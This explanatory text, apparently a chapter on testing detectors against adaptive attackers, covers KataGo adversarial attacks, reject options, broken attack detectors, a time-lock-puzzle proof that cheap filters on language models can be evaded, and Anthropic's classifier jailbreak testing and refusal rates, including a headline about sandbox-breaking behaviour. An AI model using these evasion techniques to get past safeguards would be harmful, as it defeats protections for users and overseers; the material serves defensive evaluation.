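People can learn the method too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacking program's games and then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer. He also beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program, whereas the attacking program won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero without further training. An attack that looks weak when a program transfers it to a new target may therefore be much stronger once a person understands it.

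### Three defences for KataGo

KataGo's developers began to train it on examples of the cyclic attack in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the retrained KataGo and two defences of their own. For one, they ran nine rounds of training KataGo to beat the latest attacker and then training the attacker to beat the new KataGo. For the other, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's.

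The table shows the share of games that attackers won, with the defender's visits per move in brackets. The first figure, from Wang and colleagues, is for a version of KataGo from May 2023, and the figure beside it is for a version from May 2024.

| Defence | Attacker that existed before the defence | Attacker trained against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Training on hand-made positions | 0 of 50 games (32) | 56% (65,536) |
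| Nine rounds of training | Under 5% (256) | 42% (65,536) |
| Different type of network | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

More search helps the defender, so the new attackers did better than the old ones under harder conditions. Testing against only the old attackers would have made all three defences look successful.

The first two defences did help, since KataGo without them lost 82% of games even with a million visits. The nine rounds also made some new attacks less effective. One attacker, trained separately from those rounds, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. Testers should therefore run the defender with the settings it uses in deployment, since a configuration that uses less compute could give very different results.

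Most of the new attackers still used a ring of stones, with a different shape or different stones inside it. People find all these variants about equally easy to defend against, but a version of KataGo that had learned to handle one often failed against the next. Another attacker found a new trick that gets KataGo to repeatedly give away two stones. This attacker won 91% of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo playing with 512 visits.

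Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. In the nine-round experiment, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. The researchers expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in settings less orderly than Go.

Operators of detectors can limit the number of attempts, keep the model private and send doubtful items to a reviewer. KataGo had none of these protections, so it had to answer every move and the attacker could practise without limit. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The results are strong evidence that excellent average performance doesn't protect a system from an attacker who searches persistently for its mistakes, but they don't establish how often attacks on a malware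 scanner would succeed.

### Letting people attack freely

The simplest way to test for unstructured attacks is to ask people to fool the detector in any way they like and pay them for each success. At the registry, they would write harmful test packages in an isolated environment. A package counts as a success if the scanner passes it and it still does its intended harm when the testers run it in that environment. This check replaces the contest's unanimous labels, because reviewers can't tell at a glance what a package does.

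Some of the testers should come from outside the team that built the detector, and they should have the same knowledge and number of attempts as the attackers in the system description. The report should state how many hours and attempts each successful attack took. Knowing that two people needed a week to fool the scanner is more useful for a risk analysis than knowing only that it can be fooled.

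Testers who are free to try anything can find weaknesses that nobody thought to include in an automated test, but failing to find any is only weak evidence that a system is secure. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the Go program KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its cyclic weakness before their program found it. Testers also can't conclude from 200 unsuccessful attacks that the system's failure rate is below 1.5%, as they could if it had handled 200 randomly chosen items correctly, because the next attacker may try something different.

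### Generating variants

Programs can try far more inputs than people can. A program might rewrite each test package in hundreds of ways, changing its structure, documentation and surrounding code while keeping its harmful function. Testers should then let the program search for variants that the scanner misses, using the scanner's results as feedback, since an attacker would do the same.

Testers need to check that every package variant that passes the scanner is still harmful. In Song and colleagues' experiments, people did not see the intended digit in 11–13% of the pictures that fooled the classifiers. If the same share of 100 packages that passed had become harmless, the scanner would have missed only 87 to 89 harmful ones.

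The results should include the success rate after 10, 100 and 1,000 queries, so that the analyst can use the figure closest to the number of queries an attacker could make. A thousand variants of one package are not a thousand independent tests, because a scanner that catches them all may only have learned to recognise the original. A generator can test only the attacks it can produce, so a clean result is not evidence that the scanner would catch others.

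### Holding back whole families of attack

Testers who train a detector on examples of one attack and test it on more examples of the same attack will probably overestimate how well it handles new attacks. Drichel, Meyer and Meyer (2024), in *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification*, found this problem in research on detectors of malicious domain names. Infected computers look up long lists of automatically generated names until they reach one that the attacker controls, and the detectors are meant to recognise such names. Of 14 earlier studies of attacks on these detectors, five did not try to improve the detector, four tested the improved detector only against attacks it had trained on, and five trained it on one attack and tested it on one or two others.

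Drichel and colleagues wrote 32 attacks, 19 of which got almost every malicious name past detectors without special training. They set no limit on how far an attack could change a name, because people do not normally see these lookups and so would not notice an odd one. To estimate performance against unknown attacks, they left one group of attacks out of the training data, tested the detector on that group, and repeated this for each group. They report that training on attacks made the detectors much more robust and also improved detection of ordinary malicious names.

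The registry could divide its test attacks into five families and train five versions of the scanner, each without one family. For family i, the miss rate is

mᵢ = (attacks from family i that pass) / (all attacks from family i),

measured on the version that has never seen that family. Suppose that the five miss rates are 5%, 6%, 7%, 8% and 54%. The average is 16%, but an attacker who discovers the last family can use it every time, so the report should give all five figures and draw attention to the highest.

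The measured miss rate depends on how testers define the families. If two families are nearly the same, the scanner can learn about one from the other, and the miss rate will look too low. Testers who hold back only whole families may also overlook failures on new variants of an attack that the scanner already knows, as KataGo's difficulties with new versions of the ring suggest. They should therefore also hold back some variants within each family.

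An operator who uses a language model without training it can test the model's instructions and filters the same way. One group writes them without seeing a particular family of attacks, and another group tests them with those attacks.

The choice of data can also distort these tests. Drichel and colleagues note that detectors trained on real network traffic caught over 99% of the names from some published attacks that had seemed effective in the laboratory. Testers should use a copy of the live detector and measure false alarms on recent harmless items, particularly unusual ones such as large games and administration tools.

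After any retraining or repair, the testers should freeze the new version and let people and programs attack it again with the same budget as before. They should also rerun the old attacks to check that the repair worked, but report the success rates of the old and new attacks separately. If attackers now need 50 times as many attempts to succeed as before, the repair has made the attack harder, and the risk analysis can use that figure even though the detector still fails.

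## Deciding whether suspicious inputs can be rejected

The KataGo experiments suggest that a detector may keep some blind spots however often its developers retrain it. It could still be safe if it rejected the inputs it was likely to get wrong. Rejecting suspicious inputs stops careless attackers and makes others work harder, but many published methods for recognising adversarial inputs have failed against attackers who knew about them.

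### The reject option

An ordinary classifier assigns one of its labels to every input, even an input that fits none of them. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) gives the example of a medical insurer's model that sorts people into three groups: high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes and low risk. The model has to put a short-sighted person in one of these groups too.

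A classifier with a reject option may refuse instead. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to its most likely label for the input x, and let τ (tau) be a threshold. The classifier answers with that label if

p(x) ≥ τ,

and refuses otherwise. Its coverage is the share of ordinary inputs that it answers. Raising τ lowers the coverage but makes the remaining answers more reliable, as in this invented example with 1,000 ordinary photographs:

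| Threshold τ | Answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never refuses) | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| 0.80 | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| 0.95 | 750 | 3 | 0.4% |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 avoids 15 wrong answers but also makes the classifier reject 135 photographs that it would have labelled correctly. The threshold of 0.80 would have met the bird-or-bicycle contest's requirement of correct labels for at least 80% of ordinary images, but 0.95 would not.

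At the invented package registry, a reject option based on the scanner's own score would add little. If reviewers check rejected packages as well as flagged ones, the registry could get the same result by flagging more packages. A reject option is more useful if it relies on separate evidence that an input is an attack.

### Wrong and confident at once

A confidence threshold catches many ordinary mistakes because wrong predictions often have lower confidence. An attacker can get past it by searching for an input that produces a wrong prediction with high confidence.

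Suppose the linear detector with 1,000 inputs and weights of 0.1 gives a malicious file an 8% chance of being harmless. To raise this to 50%, the attacker has to move each input by 0.025. If the detector refuses to answer unless it is at least 95% sure, the attacker has to move each input by about 0.054. The threshold more than doubles the required change, but the change is still small.

For deep networks, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, use a search with a setting for confidence. To make a network give an image x the wrong label t, they look for the altered image x′ that minimises

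‖x′ − x‖² + c × max(M − Z, −κ).

Z is the network's score for t, M is its highest score for any other label, and c sets the importance of fooling the network relative to keeping the change small. The search raises Z relative to M until the lead reaches κ (kappa), so a tie is enough when κ is 0, while t must lead by 3 when κ is 3. When only two labels are plausible, a lead of 3 gives t a probability of 95%. An attacker who knows or guesses the threshold can therefore set κ high enough to pass it.

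### Ten methods for detecting attacks

An attack detector looks for signs of tampering in an input so that the system can reject it. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, mostly on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They considered attackers who did not know about the detector, attackers who knew how it worked but not its parameters, and attackers who knew both.

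For several of the attacks with full knowledge, they combined the classifier and the attack detector into one classifier with all the original labels and an extra one, "attack", which it assigned whenever the detector flagged the image. They then ran their usual search for an image that received a chosen wrong label. Any such image was both misclassified by the original classifier and missed by the detector.

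All ten methods failed against an attacker with full knowledge. These are the results for three of them:

| How the method looks for attacks | Images | Attacks caught if the attacker does not know about it | Change needed by an attacker who does, compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the classifier with an extra "adversarial" label | Digits | 98.5% | 1.1× |
| Examines the classifier's inner layers with a second network | Photographs | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 1.3× |
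| Switches off random parts of the network and checks whether the answer varies | Photographs | 95% | about 5× |

People still couldn't see the altered photographs' changes, even when they were five times as large.

Grosse and colleagues, who proposed the extra label, reported in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) that the label either caught more than 80% of attacks or increased the change that attackers needed by more than 150%. Carlini and Wagner used a stronger search, aimed at the defended model, and measured an increase of 10%. Keeping the model's parameters secret hardly helped. An attacker who trained a similar model on different data succeeded 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than the same attack needed against an undefended model.

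The random method still caught 60% of the altered images in the first attack. A second attack searched for images that fooled many randomised copies of the network at once, and succeeded 98% of the time.

Another method appeared to work only because the digit images have almost completely black borders. Attacks left faint marks there, which the method detected. It found no difference between ordinary and altered photographs, which have no such border.

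False alarms alone would rule out some of these methods. On photographs, the extra label had to reject 40% of ordinary images to catch 70% of attacks. At the registry, a 40% false alarm rate would send about 4,000 harmless packages a day to reviewers, or 665 hours of work. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the share of attacks caught at a false alarm rate of 1%, which at the registry would mean about 100 harmless packages and 17 hours of review a day.

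### From rejecting attacks to classifying them

Later attack detectors fared little better. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) notes that re-evaluations completely broke many of them. He also proves that any classifier that withstands changes of up to ε with a reject option can be used to build a slower one that withstands changes of up to ε/2 without it. This result offers a way to recognise an implausible claim about a detector before anyone has broken it.

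A classifier with a reject option is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered image within ε of x, either gives the right label or refuses to answer. Refusing x itself counts as an error, so a classifier that refuses everything is not robust.

The new classifier receives an altered image x̂ that is at most ε/2 away from x. It doesn't know x. It works as follows:

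1. Run g on x̂. If g answers, give the same answer.
2. If g refuses, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that g answers, and give that answer.

If g is robust on x, the result is always correct. Any answer in step 1 is right because x̂ is within ε of x. The search in step 2 always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and g answers it. The search may find a different image x′ first, but x′ is at most

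ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

away from x, so g's answer for x′ is right too.

Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. If a sender sends every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two errors in each group of three, because two errors can't turn 000 into 111. The receiver can correct only one error per group, by choosing whichever of 000 and 111 is closer to the bits received.

Tramèr also proves the converse, that one can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a slow one that is robust at ε with a reject option. The new classifier rejects any input that has a differently labelled image within ε/2. If running time doesn't matter, a reject option therefore at best doubles the size of the changes a model can withstand.

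### Checking published claims

To check a claim, Tramèr halves the distance and compares the claimed robustness with that of the best ordinary classifier known at the halved distance. One paper claimed that its method for small photographs correctly labels or rejects 75% of images under attack at a distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier that labels 75% correctly at 1.45, where the best known classifier managed only 30%. Tramèr checked 14 published methods, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time, though none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough.

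There are good reasons to doubt those 12 claims, although the theorem does not prove them false. Most of the papers tested only fixed attacks, which were not designed to avoid detection. One method was claimed to handle changes to digits that were larger than the average distance between an image of one digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large can often replace a 3 with a genuine 8.

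Results for methods with a mathematical guarantee closely match the theorem. When each pixel could change by up to 8/255, the best method with a reject option had guarantees for 37% of small photographs. The best ordinary classifier had guarantees for 39% when each pixel could change by up to half that amount.

The theorem does not account for running time. Nobody knows how to do the search in step 2 efficiently for a deep network, so a fast classifier that can reject inputs might be robust even if no fast classifier without that option is equally robust. Tramèr thinks this is unlikely for images, because a lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, but he leaves the question open.

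The proof also requires that the direct distance from x to x′ is never longer than the distance through x̂. The usual measure of a sticker's size on an image, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, doesn't meet this condition. Unstructured attacks may have no original x. The theorem is therefore good for checking claims about small changes, but it can't be used to predict how well a malware scanner will recognise attacks.

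### Guarantees without a distance

A reject option can provide guarantees against any input, under strong assumptions. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT course, explains a method that Goldwasser and colleagues published in 2020. The classifier searches for two rules that both fit its training data but disagree about the new input, and it rejects the input if it finds such a pair.

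Suppose that a scanner gives each file a single score, and that files above some unknown cut-off are malicious. In the training data, harmless files score 3 or less and malicious ones 7 or more. Cut-offs of 4 and 6 both fit these data but would classify a file that scores 5 differently, so the scanner rejects that file. It classifies only files that score 3 or less, or 7 or more, because every cut-off that fits the data gives the same result for them. Those results are always right, whatever the attacker submits, and with enough training data few ordinary files fall into the gap.

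The guarantee holds only if the true rule is among those the scanner considers, and nobody can establish this for malware. A large neural network can fit the same training data in so many ways that two versions would probably disagree about almost any new file, so the scanner would refuse nearly everything.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove a more general result for classification tasks that a model can learn. For every such task, at least one of these exists:

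- an attack that fools every defender with much less computing power than the attacker (roughly the square root), while the defender flags the attacks about as often as ordinary inputs
- a defence that, against every attacker with similarly limited computing power, either answers mostly correctly or flags attacks at a different rate from ordinary inputs.

The proof does not show which of the two exists for a task such as finding malware. The guarantees are also weak. With one choice of settings, the defence may be wrong on up to 54% of the attacker's inputs, or its flag rates may differ by only 0.1 percentage points. An operator could hardly use such a small difference to decide which inputs to refuse.

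### Cheap filters for language models

Operators often protect a chatbot with a safeguard classifier that is much smaller than the chatbot's model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this fails for some possible models. Given any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, they can construct a model and harmful prompts for it such that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

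The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle hides a message that anyone can recover, but only after a long series of calculations that each depend on the one before. The standard version uses repeated squaring. Start with 2 and square it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. The result is 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut:

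- 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60.
- 2⁴ = 16, the same result without ten squarings.

Small numbers such as 77 are easy to factor, but nobody knows a practical way to factor a suitably chosen number with many hundreds of digits. Without the factors, a solver has to do every squaring in turn.

In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the seemingly random word choices of an innocent prompt. The filter can't distinguish these word choices from truly random ones without solving the puzzle, which it doesn't have time to do. The model has enough time, so it solves the puzzle and carries out the request.

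The researchers built this model for the proof, and ordinary chatbots are not designed to look for hidden puzzles. Marinov and Fitzgerald stress that the theorem does not show that any particular chatbot in use is vulnerable. Ball and colleagues respond to this kind of objection in the version they published a year later, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026). They argue that an outside body may have to filter a model it cannot inspect, so its filter should work whatever the model does internally. This is a good reason not to rely on a low-compute filter for an untrusted model. It is less relevant to an operator who wants to know how often a filter will fail on a model they know well.

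The main theorem of Ball and colleagues covers only filters that are much faster than the model, so Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is too broad when it summarises the result as showing that such systems "can never be completely safe". Ball and colleagues also prove versions for more powerful filters under further conditions. In one, the model shares a secret key with the attacker, and in another it publishes a key that the attacker can use. A third version covers filters that check the model's answers. Even a filter that runs for longer than the model can miss harmful answers, but only where the harm is hard to recognise from the text.

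The main theorem does not rule out a filter that has access to the model's internal workings and about as much computing power as the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald caution that attackers might still find inputs that fool such a filter. A filter that uses little computing power may also stop most attacks in practice, since the theorem concerns the worst case. Developers also train chatbots themselves to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can bypass that training too.

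### What refusals still achieve

Rejection can make an attack take more effort even when it can't prevent one. Papernot expects attackers to adapt to any confidence threshold, but with more effort. Suppose the registry adds a rule that refuses 90% of the malicious packages that would otherwise pass the scanner. If attempts are independent, an attacker then needs ten times as many on average. Evtimov and colleagues recommend combining rejection with submission procedures that make adversarial inputs take more effort. For example, the registry could require proof of identity for each new account, so that making ten times as many attempts would take more than a few minutes' extra work.

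The refused attempts also leave evidence. If the registry refuses 1% of harmless packages at random, an honest publisher with ten uploads has about a one in 9,000 chance of three or more refusals. An account with nine refusals in ten uploads therefore deserves a closer look, although the publisher may just write unusual software. Papernot argues that reliable records of this kind would help researchers learn how often attackers exploit a model's weaknesses. The records won't show an attacker who practises on a private copy of the scanner, and an attacker who uses a new account for each attempt will be harder to identify.

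Unskilled attackers are the easiest to stop. The detection methods that Carlini and Wagner defeated had still caught as many as 98.5% of attacks by people who didn't know about the methods. A rule can also block exact copies of known tricks, such as the FRUITSHELL comments. A saboteur could trigger the rule deliberately, so testers should also measure its false alarm rate under attack.

To measure how much protection a refusal rule adds, testers should attack the scanner and the rule together, counting an attack as successful only if the scanner passes a harmful package and the rule doesn't refuse it. The rule should be set to refuse no more harmless packages than the reviewers can handle. One group of testers should work without knowing about the rule, and another should have a copy of it to use in searching for attacks. If the informed group succeeds almost as often as it would without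 the rule, the registry should count on the rule only against unskilled attackers and shouldn't relax any other check because of it.

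## Calculating the risk and choosing a fallback

The hypothetical package registry receives 10,000 uploads on an average day, 20 of them malicious, and its scanner misses one of those 20. That figure holds only while no attacker adapts to the scanner. To calculate the risk when attackers do adapt, an analyst has to estimate how many of them know a way past the scanner, how often it works and how many attempts each attacker gets. The risk also depends on what the registry does with uploads that the scanner leaves unclassified.

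### The registry with an adversary

Suppose that half of the malicious packages use an evasion that works 90% of the time. The scanner misses 9 of those 10 packages and 5% of the other 10, so misses rise from 1 to 9.5 a day. In general,

misses = N × [(1 − h) × m + h × e],

where N is the number of malicious uploads, h is the share that use the evasion, m is the ordinary miss rate and e is the evasion's success rate. With N = 20 and m = 5%, the daily misses are:

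| Share of malicious packages that use the evasion | Evasion works 35% of the time | Evasion works 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 9.5 |
| 100% | 7.0 | 18.0 |

Testers can measure e, but h depends on what attackers choose to do. The registry can look for the evasion in the malicious packages it catches, but the raw count understates how common the evasion is. If 10 of 20 malicious packages use the 90% evasion, the scanner catches one package that uses it and 9.5 that don't, so the evasion appears in fewer than a tenth of the packages caught. Dividing each count by its catch rate recovers the true numbers, 1/0.10 = 10 packages with the evasion and 9.5/0.95 = 10 without it.

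An operator who watches only the scanner's overall error rate and the reviewers' workload would notice nothing wrong. The error rate rises only from 1.0% to 1.1%, because almost all uploads are harmless. Reviewers see about 110 flagged packages a day instead of 119, which saves them more than an hour.

The harm also depends on how long a malicious package stays available. If 200 people download each one before somebody removes it, an increase from 1 to 9.5 misses a day raises the number of people exposed daily from 200 to 1,900. If downloads arrive at a steady rate, removing packages twice as fast prevents as much harm as halving the misses, and it may be cheaper than improving the scanner.

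### More than one attempt

An evasion that works 90% of the time is a pessimistic assumption. The best techniques in Fetterman's collection of real malware worked in about 35% of test runs. But an attacker who can make five independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.35)⁵ = 1 − 0.116 ≈ 88%,

so persistence makes the weaker evasion almost as dangerous as the stronger one.

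Attempts are independent if the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. An average of 35% can arise in several ways, and the difference matters a great deal over five attempts:

| How the 35% arises | Success in one attempt | Success in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every package has a 35% chance each time | 35% | 88% |
| Half of the packages have a 60% chance each time and half have a 10% chance | 35% | 70% |
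| 35% of the packages always pass and the others never do | 35% | 35% |

An attacker who resubmits the same package is probably near the bottom of the table, since the scanner will often repeat its verdict. Rewriting the package each time makes the attempts more independent. An attacker who learns from failures can do better than any row of the table. If the chance of success rises by ten points with each attempt, from 35% to 75%, at least one of the five attempts succeeds almost 99% of the time. A registry that adds a rule after catching the first version lowers the chances of later attempts.

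Testers can find out which case applies by giving each of 100 test packages up to five attempts, revising the packages between attempts as an attacker would, and counting how many get through at least once.

The lockouts that Evtimov and colleagues recommend reduce the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 35% chance of success and the registry closes an account after two malicious uploads, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 88% to 58%. But an attacker with three accounts gets six attempts, which raises the chance to 92%, so it helps to check the uploads as well as the accounts. Evtimov and colleagues cite a proposal to recognise and block the series of queries attackers use to find out which changes affect a model's answer. At the registry, ten nearly identical packages from ten new accounts would be a similar warning sign.

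### Fail open or fail closed

If the registry fails open, malware gets through whenever the scanner gives no verdict on it. If it fails closed, packages without a verdict are held for review, and a saboteur can create about 83 hours of work by uploading 500 junk packages that each take 10 minutes to review. The registry's three reviewers have 24 hours a day between them, and ordinary work takes about 20, which leaves 4 to spare. One day of this attack would therefore leave a backlog of about 79 hours, which would take them about 20 days to clear.

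Suppose that both problems occur on the same day. On top of the ordinary uploads, a saboteur sends 500 junk packages from 20 accounts, and the scanner refuses them all. As in the earlier example of forced refusals, the scanner also refuses 10 of the day's 20 malicious packages, and the registry can add a second check. This check uses fixed rules and a sandbox run instead of AI. It misses 20% of malware and flags 2% of harmless packages. Reviewers recognise all the malware they examine.

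| What happens to a refused package | Malicious packages published | Hours of review | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The registry publishes it (fail open) | 10.5 | 18 | An attacker only has to cause a refusal |
| A reviewer examines it (fail closed) | 0.5 | 103 | Junk fills the queue |
| A reviewer examines it, with a limit of five refused packages per account per day | 0.5 | 37 | An attacker can open more accounts |
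| The second check examines it, and the registry publishes what passes | 2.5 | 21 | An attacker can also evade the second check |
| As above, with a one-day delay in which outside researchers find half of the remaining malware | 1.5 | 21 | Urgent fixes arrive a day late |

The second check saves the most work because it uses computing time instead of people's time. Reviewers would have to work more hours again if the saboteur learned how to trigger the check's rules.

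Upload limits need few resources, but they depend on knowing who is uploading. *Input threats*, part of a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends a limit for each user, key or session and a total limit for everyone together. Where identity is unreliable, it suggests using the network address or device instead. The total limit deals with attackers who use many accounts but has the same weakness as a daily spending budget, so the registry could apply it only to new accounts. OWASP notes that limits may not suit systems such as emergency dispatch, or security monitoring that has to analyse all traffic. A network monitor can't leave traffic until the next day, as a registry can with uploads.

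A delay helps only if someone or something examines the package in the meantime. PyPI quarantined the six Hades packages between 3 and 23 minutes after publication. If researchers could have examined them during a one-hour hold, the packages might never have reached a user. Even an hour may be too long to hold a fix for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, so the registry needs to let publishers request an immediate review.

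A priority queue lets the registry choose which updates wait, though the total work stays the same. The registry could review updates to widely used packages first and updates from new accounts last. An attacker with a stolen password would then also go to the front of the queue, so priority updates should be reviewed sooner but just as thoroughly.

The registry can choose its response to a suspicious upload as OWASP suggests, according to how certain the detection is and how much damage the attack could do. The options include removing the suspicious part and continuing, slowing or suspending the account, and asking a person to investigate. If the scanner refuses a package, the registry might remove the comments and scan it again, then send it to the second check if the scanner still refuses.

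### When the queue becomes too long

Whether a refused package is worth a review depends on how likely it is to be malicious. Let π be that probability, R the cost of a review and M the cost of publishing a malicious package. If we ignore the cost of delay to publishers, holding the package is worthwhile when

π × M > R, which is the same as π > R/M.

If a malicious package causes 40 hours of clean-up and a review takes 10 minutes, the threshold is 1/240, or about 0.4%. In the scenario above, 10 of the 510 refused packages are malicious, which is 2%, so the registry should hold them.

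Attackers can change π. If the saboteur sends 5,000 junk packages instead of 500, only 0.2% of the refused packages are malicious. Reviewing them all would take 835 hours and prevent 400 hours of clean-up, so a manager who followed the formula would tell the staff to publish everything. The malware would then get through without fooling the scanner or a reviewer. The saboteur may also be the malware's author.

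The formula is still useful if the registry applies it to smaller groups. Thousands of similar packages from new accounts can form one group. Reviewers can examine a few of them and leave the others on hold. A refused update from an established publisher belongs in a different group. The registry should also decide who may change the fallback, and for how long, before an attack happens, since an attacker can work out how much junk to send if the rule is to publish everything once the queue reaches a certain length.

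### Layers that fail together

A second detector can also examine every package that the first one passes. If it misses 20% of malware and its errors are independent of the first detector's, it cuts the registry's daily misses from 9.5 to 9.5 × 0.2 = 1.9. If the evasion works against both detectors, the 9 packages that used it to get past the first also get past the second. The second detector then reduces only the other 0.5 misses, to 0.1, for a total of 9.1 a day.

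Most real pairs of detectors are probably between these extremes. If s is the share of successful evasions that also fool the second detector, then

misses = 9 × s + 0.1.

Even if s is only 50%, 4.6 malicious packages get through each day. Testers can measure s by running the packages that fooled the first detector through the second. They should then search for packages that fool both, as an informed attacker would. In 2020, Evtimov and colleagues recommended using several models to check each other, but they listed as an open question whether one input could fool both a model and the filter in front of it.

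Adding a layer also creates false alarms. If the second detector wrongly flags 1% of the 9,880 harmless packages that pass the first, reviewers get about 99 more packages, or 16 hours of work. If both detectors make the same false alarms, the second adds less work, but both may also miss the same malicious packages.

Detectors are more likely to fail in different ways if they examine different evidence. A sandbox records what a package does, so a comment has no direct effect on it. The same comment may mislead two language models that read the same file, even if different companies made them. A human reviewer who sees the scanner's explanation first may also make the same mistake as the scanner.

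Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on safeguards for Anthropic's Claude models in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They combined a classifier that reads the text of a conversation with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the numbers the chatbot computes internally while it writes. The scores of these two agreed less closely than those of two classifiers that both read the text. Combining the probe with the larger text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers, although the probe needs almost no computing time. The experiment used recorded attacks that were not designed to defeat the combination. The researchers also chose the weight for each score using the same data as the test, though equal weights did almost as well.

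Grading one detector against another can hide the cases that both miss. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a check in which Claude assesses a conversation after answering. The check flags 78% of the harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags. If that classifier catches 80% of all harmful conversations and the check catches none of the rest, the check catches about 62% of all harmful conversations.

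### How one developer measures its safeguards

Anthropic's papers on its safeguard classifiers are a useful example because they report refusals and compute use as well as attacks. The classifiers learn from examples based on written rules about what a model may discuss. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first generation, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the second.

| | First generation (2025) | Second generation (January 2026) |
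|---|---|---|
| Refusals on ordinary traffic, as first published | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Refusals on ordinary traffic, in the 2026 comparison | 0.073% | 0.05% |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries, 87% lower than the first generation's. The researchers ran the new system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month and counted the real queries it would have refused. That count includes any justified refusals, so the rate of false alarms may be lower. The 87% drop is measured from the 0.38% published in 2025. In the researchers' own comparison, the older design refused 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. An intermediate version refused 0.036%, less than the new system.

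The system saves computation by sending suspicious conversations to a second stage instead of refusing them. Out of every 10,000 queries, the probe passes about 550 to a larger classifier, and the system refuses 5. The other 545 alarms would be intolerable if each one blocked a user, but here each one only uses some computing time. An attacker could try to make every request look suspicious. Since nearly all of the added computation comes from the larger classifier, it would then rise from about 1% to perhaps 18%, and an operator can plan for that. The registry could do the same, with a light scan for every package and a heavier one for the doubtful 5%.

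Outside testers, whom Anthropic paid for successful attacks, spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the second-generation system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, after 30 hours of work. Testers had found 13 such weaknesses in the older design in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would find about 3.7 on average, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time, so the result suggests that the newer system is better but doesn't establish it.

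Who did the testing is also more informative than how many hours they spent. Paid testers found no method that worked on every target question against an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme found one, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Newer figures concern Claude Fable 5 and its successors, whose safeguards cover far more topics. When a request triggers a safeguard, the system usually sends the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that outsiders had found no universal jailbreak (one method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden answers) in over 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. The 5% isn't comparable with the earlier 0.05%, because a session contains many requests. If a session has 20 requests and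 each may trigger the safeguard independently with the same probability, 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.26% of requests.

Anthropic then changed the safeguards several times. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocked a reported bypass in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Three later announcements reported fewer interruptions: Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), its *Made with Fable 5.1*, and the release of Fable 5.2, covered in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

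| Date (2026) | Change | Reported effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch of Fable 5 | Switches to another model in under 5% of sessions |
| 1 July | Classifier for the reported bypass | More false alarms in routine coding |
| 7 August | Narrower biology rules | About 85% fewer switches on biology requests |
| September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session |
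| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 (60% fewer for cybersecurity, 40% fewer for biology) |

A fall in refusals doesn't necessarily mean that a classifier has become more accurate. Part of the September improvement came from Anthropic allowing Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, which the company had previously blocked. Anthropic says the safeguards of Fable 5.2 are as robust as those of 5.1, but this is its own assessment from early testing. An operator also can't work out from the relative reductions how many of its requests will fail, because that depends on its own traffic. A registry that scans malware all day will trigger the cybersecurity safeguards far more often than an average user.

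### The EU AI Act and security standards

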